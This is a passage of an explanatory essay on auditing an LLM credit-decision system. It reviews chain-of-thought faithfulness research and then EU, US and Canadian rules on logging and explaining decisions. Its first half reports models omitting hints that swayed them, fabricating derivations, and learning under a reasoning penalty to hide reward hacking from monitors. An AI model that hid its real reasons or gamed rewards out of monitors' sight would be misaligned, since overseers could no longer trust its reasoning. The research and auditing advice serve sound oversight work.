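Attribution graphs showed that one such account was wrong. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it combined a rough sum ("something near 36" plus "something near 60") with other features for addition. Asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues list this among the failures of chains of thought. But Haiku gave its description after the answer, so the case is mainly evidence against relying on explanations that a model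 gives afterward.

Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can also mislead. Barez and colleagues describe another case, in which a model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that arrived at 4, but its internal features showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and made up an intermediate value of 0.8 to get there.

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Its steps must affect the answer, the answer must depend on nothing else, the text must include every decisive factor, and the steps must follow logically. The last condition is doubtful, as they partly concede. If C denied a loan because it added up the debts wrongly, a paragraph containing the wrong sum would faithfully explain a bad decision.

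### Planting a hint

Nobody can read all of a model's reasons off its weights, so researchers plant a reason and see whether the text mentions it. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a particular wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer switched to the hinted one.
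4. Count how many of these chains of thought acknowledge the hint.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 Anthropic study, added six types of hint to questions from two standard tests, one of general knowledge and one of graduate-level science. Young (2026) summarises the results in *Lie to Me*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Written reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so long, careful reasoning is not a sign of openness. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

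Chua and Evans (2025) used a similar test in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* and found that DeepSeek-R1 described the hint's influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for an older DeepSeek model without reasoning training.

Young repeated Anthropic's design on 12 open models, including several that were new in early 2026. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference. The rate also depended heavily on the type of hint.

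| What the hint said | Answers switched | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

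The sixth type of hint, which moved the target answer to the first position, switched only 186 answers, and Young left it out of the comparison.

The models mostly mentioned hints that involved breaking a rule and often left out social pressure. This is a problem for a bank, because a loan officer's remark in the file, such as "I'd turn this one down", is much more like the professor's opinion than a stolen answer key. A model could be influenced by the remark without mentioning it.

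These percentages depend heavily on the method used to judge the text. For the professor hint, Claude Sonnet 4 found an acknowledgement in 53.9 percent of cases, while a keyword search backed by three other models found one in 97.3 percent. A chain can mention the professor without indicating that the professor's view decided the answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test and 39 percent in Anthropic's, and Young suggests that blunter hints, a changed model and a looser definition of acknowledgement account for the gap. The rates are useful for comparing models within one study, but they do not measure how often a model's stated reasons are true.

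Chance also distorts these rates. Suppose the bank takes 100 files that C approved and adds a note that a senior underwriter favours denial. C now denies 40, and 24 of the 40 paragraphs mention the note, a rate of 60 percent. But C samples its verdicts, and when the bank reruns the same files without the note, C denies 10 of them. The note caused only about 30 of the denials. The others had no influence to report, so the true rate could be as high as 24 out of 30, or 80 percent. Young ran each question once with each hint, at temperature zero, which does not rule out such accidental switches. They would lower the measured rate most for weak hints, such as the one about an earlier conversation.

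Misleading reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for models that gave the same answer to two questions that required opposite answers, with a different argument each time. If C agreed that file 1 was riskier than file 2 and also that file 2 was riskier than file 1, at least one of its two arguments could not be the real basis for its answer. Reasoning models also did this, though less than other models.

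### Editing the reasoning and watching the answer

A second kind of test is to change the text. If the bank deletes a sentence from C's paragraph and C still denies the loan, the decision apparently did not depend on that sentence.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus. The tasks were school mathematics and judging whether a text was positive or negative. In the general-purpose models, fewer than 18 percent of the steps were necessary to the answer. The share was higher in models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, but having a visible reasoning mode did not guarantee a higher share. When Grok-4 judged sentiment in its reasoning mode, only 1.4 percent of steps were necessary, a smaller share than in its ordinary mode.

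A step in the written reasoning can be a reason for the decision even if deleting it doesn't change the decision. Suppose system A's applicant had both an unpaid default and a debt ratio of 43. Both facts count against the applicant, but deleting either one wouldn't change the denial because the other is enough. Language models can often reach the same answer in several ways too. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that still answers 12 for the square root of 144 after someone deletes the line "144 = 12 × 12", since it can recall the fact without reading it. An edited text may also be unlike anything the model would generate, which makes the model's response to it hard to interpret. Resampling avoids this second problem by having the model generate the replacement.

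In a much larger experiment, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, added errors and distractions to correct reasoning. They took problems in mathematics, science and logic that nine open models had all solved, cut each chain at five different points, and made one of seven changes:

- a rewording of everything so far
- a correct step by another model
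- random letters
- a paragraph from Wikipedia
- a wrong step
- an invented mathematical fact
- the opening of a chain on an unrelated topic

The original model then continued the chain eight times.

The models nearly always recovered, and the two strongest stayed above 99 percent accuracy after as many as five wrong steps in a row. Their continuations show that they still responded to the changed text. After a passage about slavery appeared in a number puzzle, one model wrote "Wait, hold on", noted that its problem was about a two-digit number, and went back to it. Sentences expressing doubt normally made up about 15 percent of the reasoning, and their share jumped after most of the changes. So when a verdict stays the same after an edit, an auditor has to read the continuation before concluding that C ignored the edited text.

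Of the changes tested, rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning reduced accuracy most consistently. The rewording removed most expressions of doubt. The models then continued in the same confident style, and several cut their reasoning by about 60 percent. A bank that made C's reasoning sound more professional before C reached its verdict might therefore change some verdicts. The experiment used only problems that the models could already solve, so it does not show how reliably C would detect its own mistake in an unfamiliar loan file.

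### Training a model to write acceptable reasons

If a bank dislikes C's paragraphs, training C to write better ones may backfire, according to evidence in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). To estimate the effect of training on written reasoning, Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the reasoning. A shortcut is a way of scoring well without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results.

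Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures showing that during training, the language of shortcuts became 61 percent rarer in the model's reasoning, while solutions with the marks of a shortcut became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. If shortcuts as a whole grew by 26 percent, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, rising from 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts taken at the start. Someone monitoring the reasoning would have missed this increase and seen a large improvement.

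In a comparable run without the reasoning in view, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause. This is a single small run, but Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues with the same outcome. In that study, models that lost reward for suspicious reasoning learned to write innocent-looking text and kept cheating.

For example, suppose the bank rewards C for predicting repayment correctly and deducts points whenever a paragraph mentions the applicant's postcode. C can avoid the deduction either by ignoring the postcode or by using it without mentioning it. If postcodes help to predict repayment, the second method earns more reward, so training favours it. C would then still use postcodes in its decisions, but the bank's reviewers could no longer see this in its paragraphs.

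The safer course for a bank is to leave C's written reasoning alone, change the postcode in a sample of files, and penalise C if its verdicts change. The letter to the applicant can be a separate text, which the bank can freely edit for tone.

Barez and colleagues address the objection that people rationalise their decisions too. They argue that nobody normally trains people to separate what they think from what they say, whereas a developer can unintentionally train a model to do so.

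### When the text carries the computation

The best-known defence of written reasoning is *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR accepts that a chain of thought leaves things out, but regards it more as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning than as a story about the model's reasoning.

A language model produces each token by passing numbers through a fixed series of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Suppose C has to add up twelve monthly debt payments and compare the total with an income of 4,000. It writes that the payments come to 1,720, which is 43 percent. If an auditor changes the total to 1,520 and C continues with 38 percent and approves the loan, the written total was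 part of the calculation. But C can probably tell that 43 is more than 40 without writing anything, so a sentence about that comparison may have no effect on its decision.

Some evidence supports this. Barez and colleagues, who are critics, cite work by Emmons and colleagues in which models struggled to evade a monitor when the task required written reasoning. They also acknowledge that Baker and colleagues caught models cheating in real training by reading their reasoning, before the models had learned from any penalty to hide it.

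Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test wrongly counts an incomplete account as a false one. They took chains that had failed the test and replaced all the text with three dots. In one small model, this changed up to 60 percent of the answers under one type of hint, so the text had affected those answers even though it never mentioned the hint.

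They also measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the text. Suppose the underwriter's note raises C's chance of denial, but C's paragraph never mentions the note. The bank can combine the two prompts with the two paragraphs:

| Prompt | Paragraph | Chance of denial |
|---|---|---|
| Without the note | Written without the note | 0.30 |
| With the note | Written without the note | 0.40 |
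| Without the note | Written with the note | 0.55 |

Adding the note while keeping the old paragraph raises the chance by 0.10, which is the direct effect. Swapping in the new paragraph while leaving out the note raises it by 0.25, which is the effect through the text. In this invented case, the note affects the decision mostly by changing what C writes, perhaps by making it emphasize the late payment. Zaman and Srivastava found an effect through the text in all nine combinations of small model and task that they tested with the professor hint, though its size relative to the direct effect varied.

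Their third argument is that more samples reveal more hints. With 16 chains per question, one small Google model had a nearly 0.9 chance of mentioning the professor at least once, although two other models stayed below 0.5 and the chance barely rose for less conversational hints. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that mentions a hint in only 10 percent of its chains would do so at least once in 16 attempts about 81 percent of the time. Still, it suggests that before the bank explains a disputed denial, it can have C write several paragraphs and look for reasons that the logged paragraph left out.

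The distinction between incomplete and false is fair, but it helps a monitor more than an applicant. Someone watching for misconduct can succeed if the text reveals it often enough. The applicant in the example would read a paragraph that helped cause the denial but doesn't explain it, because it describes a late payment and omits the underwriter's note that changed the odds.

Writing out its reasoning may improve a model's answers even if the model does not rely on what the words mean. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which models solved more problems after producing meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, and others in which models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. Extra tokens give a model more computation regardless of their content. The bank should therefore change particular numbers and claims in C's paragraph, as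 in the example of the twelve payments, and check whether the verdict changes accordingly. It can also have C decide a large set of files without writing a paragraph. If the verdicts hardly change, C does not need its written reasoning for this kind of work, and the bank has little ground for presenting that reasoning as the reason for a verdict.

### Summaries and hidden reasoning

The bank can run these tests only if it has the original reasoning text. By mid-2025, the standard services of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were returning summaries of their leading models' reasoning instead of the full text. The terms vary by model and change with new releases, so the bank needs them in writing for the exact version it uses.

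A summary is a separate text that played no part in producing the verdict. It may omit the one sentence that mattered, and the bank cannot use it to resume the original reasoning partway through. Some services also return the reasoning in an encrypted form that customers can store and send back but cannot read. The encrypted copy may be worth keeping in case the provider agrees to decrypt it for an auditor.

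Hidden reasoning also complicates the difference between reasons given before and after a decision. If C is a reasoning model, it may work through the file in a hidden chain of reasoning before writing the paragraph that the bank sees. That paragraph still comes before the word "deny", but if C already reached its decision in the hidden chain, as it may have, the paragraph is closer to a justification given afterwards.

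In Young's data, words related to the hint appeared on average in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6 percent of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero, so a company that logged only its answers would have found no mention of the hints. Young describes this gap as suppression. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and nobody asked the models to list what had influenced them. Moreover, a keyword match shows only that the text mentioned the hint.

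With an open model, the bank can log the full reasoning or regenerate it from a complete decision record. With a closed model, it can ask the provider to keep the original reasoning and release it to an auditor in a dispute. If the provider refuses, the bank can still change the file, rerun the model and count the verdicts, which requires no access to the reasoning.

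## What the law requires to be recorded and explained

Even if the provider of system C refuses to release the system's reasoning, the bank may still have to give the applicant an explanation. How much it must explain depends on where the applicant lives and, in Europe, on whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. It rarely depends on whether the system is deterministic or stochastic, because lawmakers mostly wrote these duties without distinguishing between the two.

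### A refused phone contract

The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lets people see the data a company holds about them. If a company makes a significant decision about someone without human involvement, Article 15 also entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of this phrase's meaning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

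An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's finances too weak. Dun & Bradstreet later sent the customer a score and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". But that score indicated very good credit, so it could not explain the refusal.

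The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic properly. The company objected, citing a trade secret, but lost in court in 2019 and then disclosed nothing more. The Vienna court enforcing the 2019 decision asked an expert what the company had to disclose to the customer. The expert said it should disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the customer's value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the company should also list the scores that the same rule had produced over twelve months, so that the customer could check this information.

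The Court of Justice instead held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because an ordinary person cannot follow them. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse a company from explaining it.

The ruling requires explanations to be both faithful and intelligible. By this standard, a bit-for-bit replay of system B, a printout of its weights and a copy of C's seed are not explanations. The word "actually" also rules out an invented account. If a calculation other than "equal weighting" led to the refusal, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain that calculation. The GDPR does not list what to log, but a bank that kept no record of a decision would struggle to show which procedure it had applied.

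For system A, one sentence about the 40 percent limit is enough. For systems like B, the Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far a change in the customer's data would have led to a different result. The bank can easily compute this counterfactual explanation, but it may not be sufficient by itself, because the Court also held that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used. B's applicant would learn little about that from a letter stating only that a debt ratio of 42.99 would have led to approval. The Court's non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes the duty more broadly and includes *how* the company used the data.

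### What "a different result" means for system C

The judgment concerns a credit score, and nothing in it suggests that the judges were considering a system that samples its decisions. For C, the suggestion about different data can be read in two ways. In the earlier example, a higher income lowered the probability of denial from 0.6 to 0.3. The bank could report that change in probability, or it could use a fixed-noise counterfactual to report what C would have decided on the day in question with the higher income.

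The wording favours the second reading, since "would have led to a different result" refers to one past event. Under that reading, the bank can comply only if it logged the noise or the state of the random number generator. But the Court requires an explanation mainly because people need one to contest a decision, and the odds are useful for that too.

With the same file and the same paragraph, C would have approved the loan 40 percent of the time, yet both readings assume that the result changes only if the data change. A letter that listed only changes to the file would omit the random draw, which was part of the procedure the bank "actually applied". The bank's safest course is to disclose that C samples its verdicts, give the odds of approval, and state how a higher income would have affected both those odds and the original verdict.

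A company cannot withhold all of this as a trade secret. Under the judgment, it has to give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally excluded access to trade secrets was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. Under this arrangement, an official can examine a bank's decision record, including C's prompt, weights and seed, while the applicant receives a short explanation.

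### Logs under the AI Act

The GDPR leaves record-keeping largely to the company, whereas the EU's AI Act regulates it directly for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess a person's creditworthiness. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system or puts its name on it, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. A bank that builds C on another company's language model can be both provider and deployer.

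| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people that the system is making or helping to make decisions about them |
| 86 | Deployer | On request, explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements |

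System A probably falls outside the Act because it only carries out rules that people wrote, and the Act defines an AI system as one that *infers* how to produce its output. B and C both count as AI systems, although B is deterministic. The definition therefore depends on whether a system infers how to produce its output, regardless of whether it is deterministic or stochastic.

Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and follow its operation. The Act lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it. For C, a bank could log the time, the model version, the file's identifier and the verdict, and arguably comply without being able to replay any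 decision. Also storing the seed and batch sizes would take very little space.

Six months is also a short time to keep the logs of a loan decision, because an applicant may not discover a problem until later. Financial institutions have to keep these logs with the other records that financial services law requires, so a bank may have to keep them longer.

Two technical standards should make Article 12 more specific. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, sets out what an AI system's logging must be able to do and a common way of organising the information about each event. Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that both were unfinished, with the international standard in final draft and the European one out for public enquiry. The European standard matters more to a bank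 because it is the one meant to create a presumption of conformity, under which a company that follows the standard counts as complying with the matching parts of the Act.

None of these articles requires an output to be repeatable. Article 15 comes closest, requiring a high-risk system to perform consistently in its accuracy and robustness. C could meet that requirement while giving different verdicts on the same file, as long as its error rate stayed stable. Of the three levels of reproduction, this requirement is closest to the distributional one.

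The Act does refer to repeatable outputs elsewhere, in a new ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent. If a system was not intended for this purpose, the provider breaks the ban only if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and adequate safeguards are missing. A one-off output that nobody can obtain again would presumably not break the ban. To apply this test to a system that samples its images, an investigator would have to run it many times.

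### New dates, and a right with little to apply to

The ban comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026. The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 12, 19 and 26, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the European Commission wanted the start date to depend on whether the standards were ready, but the Parliament and the member states insisted on fixed dates.

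The Omnibus did not postpone *Article 86* of the AI Act, the right to an explanation, which is in a different chapter from the postponed rules. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, so the right already applies. However, it covers only decisions that rely on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk before then, and an applicant could reply that the Act's annex already lists credit scoring. The bank's argument seems stronger, because the annex takes effect through the postponed classification rules.

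Systems already in use may be exempt for longer. Under the European Union's amended text, the Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, the text exempts an unchanged version of B from Article 86 as well as from the logging duties. It is unclear whether retraining B on newer records is a significant design change. C would probably lose the exemption sooner, because providers retire language models and the bank would have to replace the one C uses.

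Applicants still have their rights under the GDPR in the meantime. The GDPR's right to an explanation covers decisions made solely by automated means, while Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes using a system's output. This difference matters most when a bank employee reviews the output and actually makes the decision.

Article 86 is easier to satisfy with the available methods than the Court's ruling is, because it requires the bank to describe only the system's role and the main elements of the decision. For C, the description of the system's role should include the random draw, since omitting it would suggest that the file alone had produced the denial.

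### A gap in the guidance for American banks

The United States has no general equivalent of these rules. Its bank regulators supervise banks' models as a source of financial risk. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the 15-year-old guidance, SR 11-7, with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. It mainly addresses banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends that a bank test a model before using it, compare its outputs with what later happens, and document its design.

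The guidance's definition of a model excludes "deterministic rule-based processes" that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The word "deterministic" is not used here to separate repeatable systems from random ones, so B, which is deterministic but statistical, is covered. A is not covered if an employee chose the 40 percent limit, but it might be if the bank derived it from a statistical study of defaults. A footnote also excludes generative AI and agents, on the grounds that they are new and changing fast.

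C therefore falls outside the main guidance on model risk, even though its decisions vary the most. The Federal Reserve notes that a bank's ordinary risk management should still determine the controls for such tools. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that this leaves bankers on their own to resolve many concerns about AI, especially about agents. A second opinion piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, interprets the exclusion as a sign that the technology is changing too fast for a fixed framework. Both views can be right, but neither piece lists what a bank should record about C.

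Even for B, the guidance is not binding, and regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. The guidance mentions interpretability measures as one way to check that a model is sound, so it treats explanation as a tool for the bank, not a duty to applicants. It does not call for repeatable outputs.

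Regulators have since begun to fill the gap. The OCC, which regulates national banks, announced the April guidance in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The bulletin also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents, "in the near future". By June, examiners were asking about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79 percent of American banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

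The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) followed on November 4 with a framework for the agency's examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US administration's current term for AI. The framework mainly covers generative AI and agents, and specifically includes credit decisions. It suggests ranking systems by the consequences of failure, their power to act and the degree of human oversight, not by their technical sophistication. A simple rule-based program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. One of the framework's sixteen components concerns documentation and auditability. However, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework does not set supervisory expectations for banks.

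Canada has taken a broader approach with Guideline E-23, which its financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published in final form in September 2025. The guideline applies to federally regulated banks and insurers from 1 May 2027. Its definition of a model includes AI, machine learning and methods based on expert judgement. An institution has to keep an inventory of its models, rate the risk of each one, and manage it from design to retirement, with stricter controls for riskier models.

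| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (United States) | Usually excluded | Covered | Excluded |
| OCC framework for examiners (United States) | Relevant mainly if it can act on its own | Mostly left to SR 26-2 | Covered |
| Guideline E-23 (Canada) | Possibly covered | Covered | Covered |

A bank can meet all of these with existing methods, because they concern how it manages its models as a whole. Meeting them would not show an individual applicant why C denied the loan.

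### The letter after an American denial

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that denies credit to send an adverse-action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must give the specific principal reasons for the denial or tell applicants that they can request them. A lender may not simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

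The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives to describe factors it actually considered. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. For scoring systems, it accepts comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and choosing the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose those people average 30 points for debt ratio, 20 for payment history and 10 for time in a job, and the applicant receives 18, 15 and 9. The shortfalls are 12, 5 and 1, so debt ratio is the first reason and payment history the second.

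B has no points to compare, but SHAP can make a similar comparison if the bank fills in the missing facts from applicants who were only just approved. The values then explain why the score was above the threshold rather than above the average for all applicants, which suits the applicant's question better. With a score of 0.5001, however, the values would add up to a very small number, and the order of the reasons could easily change from one run of SHAP to the next.

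For C, the bank can change one fact at a time, run the system repeatedly and rank the facts by their effect on the odds of denial. C's own paragraph is weaker evidence because it may omit a factor that influenced the verdict. The random draw is harder to explain. The commentary forbids lenders to leave out a principal reason, but Regulation B treats the reasons for a denial as facts about the applicant or the loan. If C would approve an applicant 70 percent of the time but denies them by chance, "debt ratio too high" names a factor that C used. The draw did more to cause the denial, however, and no standard reason covers it. A bank could avoid the problem by having C take the higher-scoring verdict instead of sampling one.

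In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rejected the excuse that an algorithm is too complex to explain, as the Court of Justice later did in Europe. A later administration can withdraw a circular, but only Congress can remove the duty to give reasons, because it is part of the Act. The duty applies to all three systems, including the two that SR 26-2 excludes.

Regulation B also requires lenders to keep consumer applications, the recorded information used to evaluate them and the statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying the applicant, more than four times the AI Act's minimum. The instructions and retrieved documents that C received probably count as information used in the evaluation. A seed may not count, because the rule's drafters had no reason to consider one, and the rule does not require the bank to be able to repeat the denial.

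### Whether a lawful explanation informs anyone

Several papers from 2026 support the criticism that a company can satisfy these laws with a technically correct explanation that tells the person little. The Court of Justice holds that the right exists mainly to let people contest decisions, but Freiesleben and colleagues proved that counterfactuals and several other common methods cannot establish that a denial was wrong. Participants in *Explanation Navigator* also drew unsupported conclusions from correct explanations. An American notice is even less informative, since it can list "debt ratio" without stating the limit the applicant exceeded.

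One reply is that the law provides other protections besides explanations. The GDPR lets people see and correct their data, and ask for a person to intervene when a company makes an automated decision about a contract. An applicant who finds someone else's late payment in the file can dispute it without understanding B.

A second reply is that such explanations are often unlawful. Even an accurate letter fails the test in the Court's ruling if it does not let the applicant understand which data the bank used. This is a convincing reading of the law, but it helps applicants little in practice, because few people would persist for years over a small contract. The Austrian customer, whose case concerned a phone contract worth €10 a month, won in 2019. More than five years later, the Court of Justice was still clarifying what that decision required, and it then left the case itself to the court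 in Vienna.

The critics also point out that the party who must explain a decision often lacks the evidence. Article 86 and the American rules place the duty on the bank, but the model may belong to a vendor. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold the code, data or methods behind their products. If C runs on a commercial service, the bank may lack the weights, the noise and the full reasoning.

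The law can shift the duty to the company that has the evidence. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. This helps explain why the customer in Austria could pursue Dun & Bradstreet and not just the phone operator. Article 25 of the AI Act instead requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs. The European Union's Omnibus made breaches of this duty subject to fines, although the duty does not apply until December 2027.

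Without the vendor's help, a bank can measure how changes to the file affect the odds that C denies it, but it cannot compute a fixed-noise counterfactual for the original denial. The bank therefore has to secure access to the seed and the original reasoning in its contract before C decides its first application.
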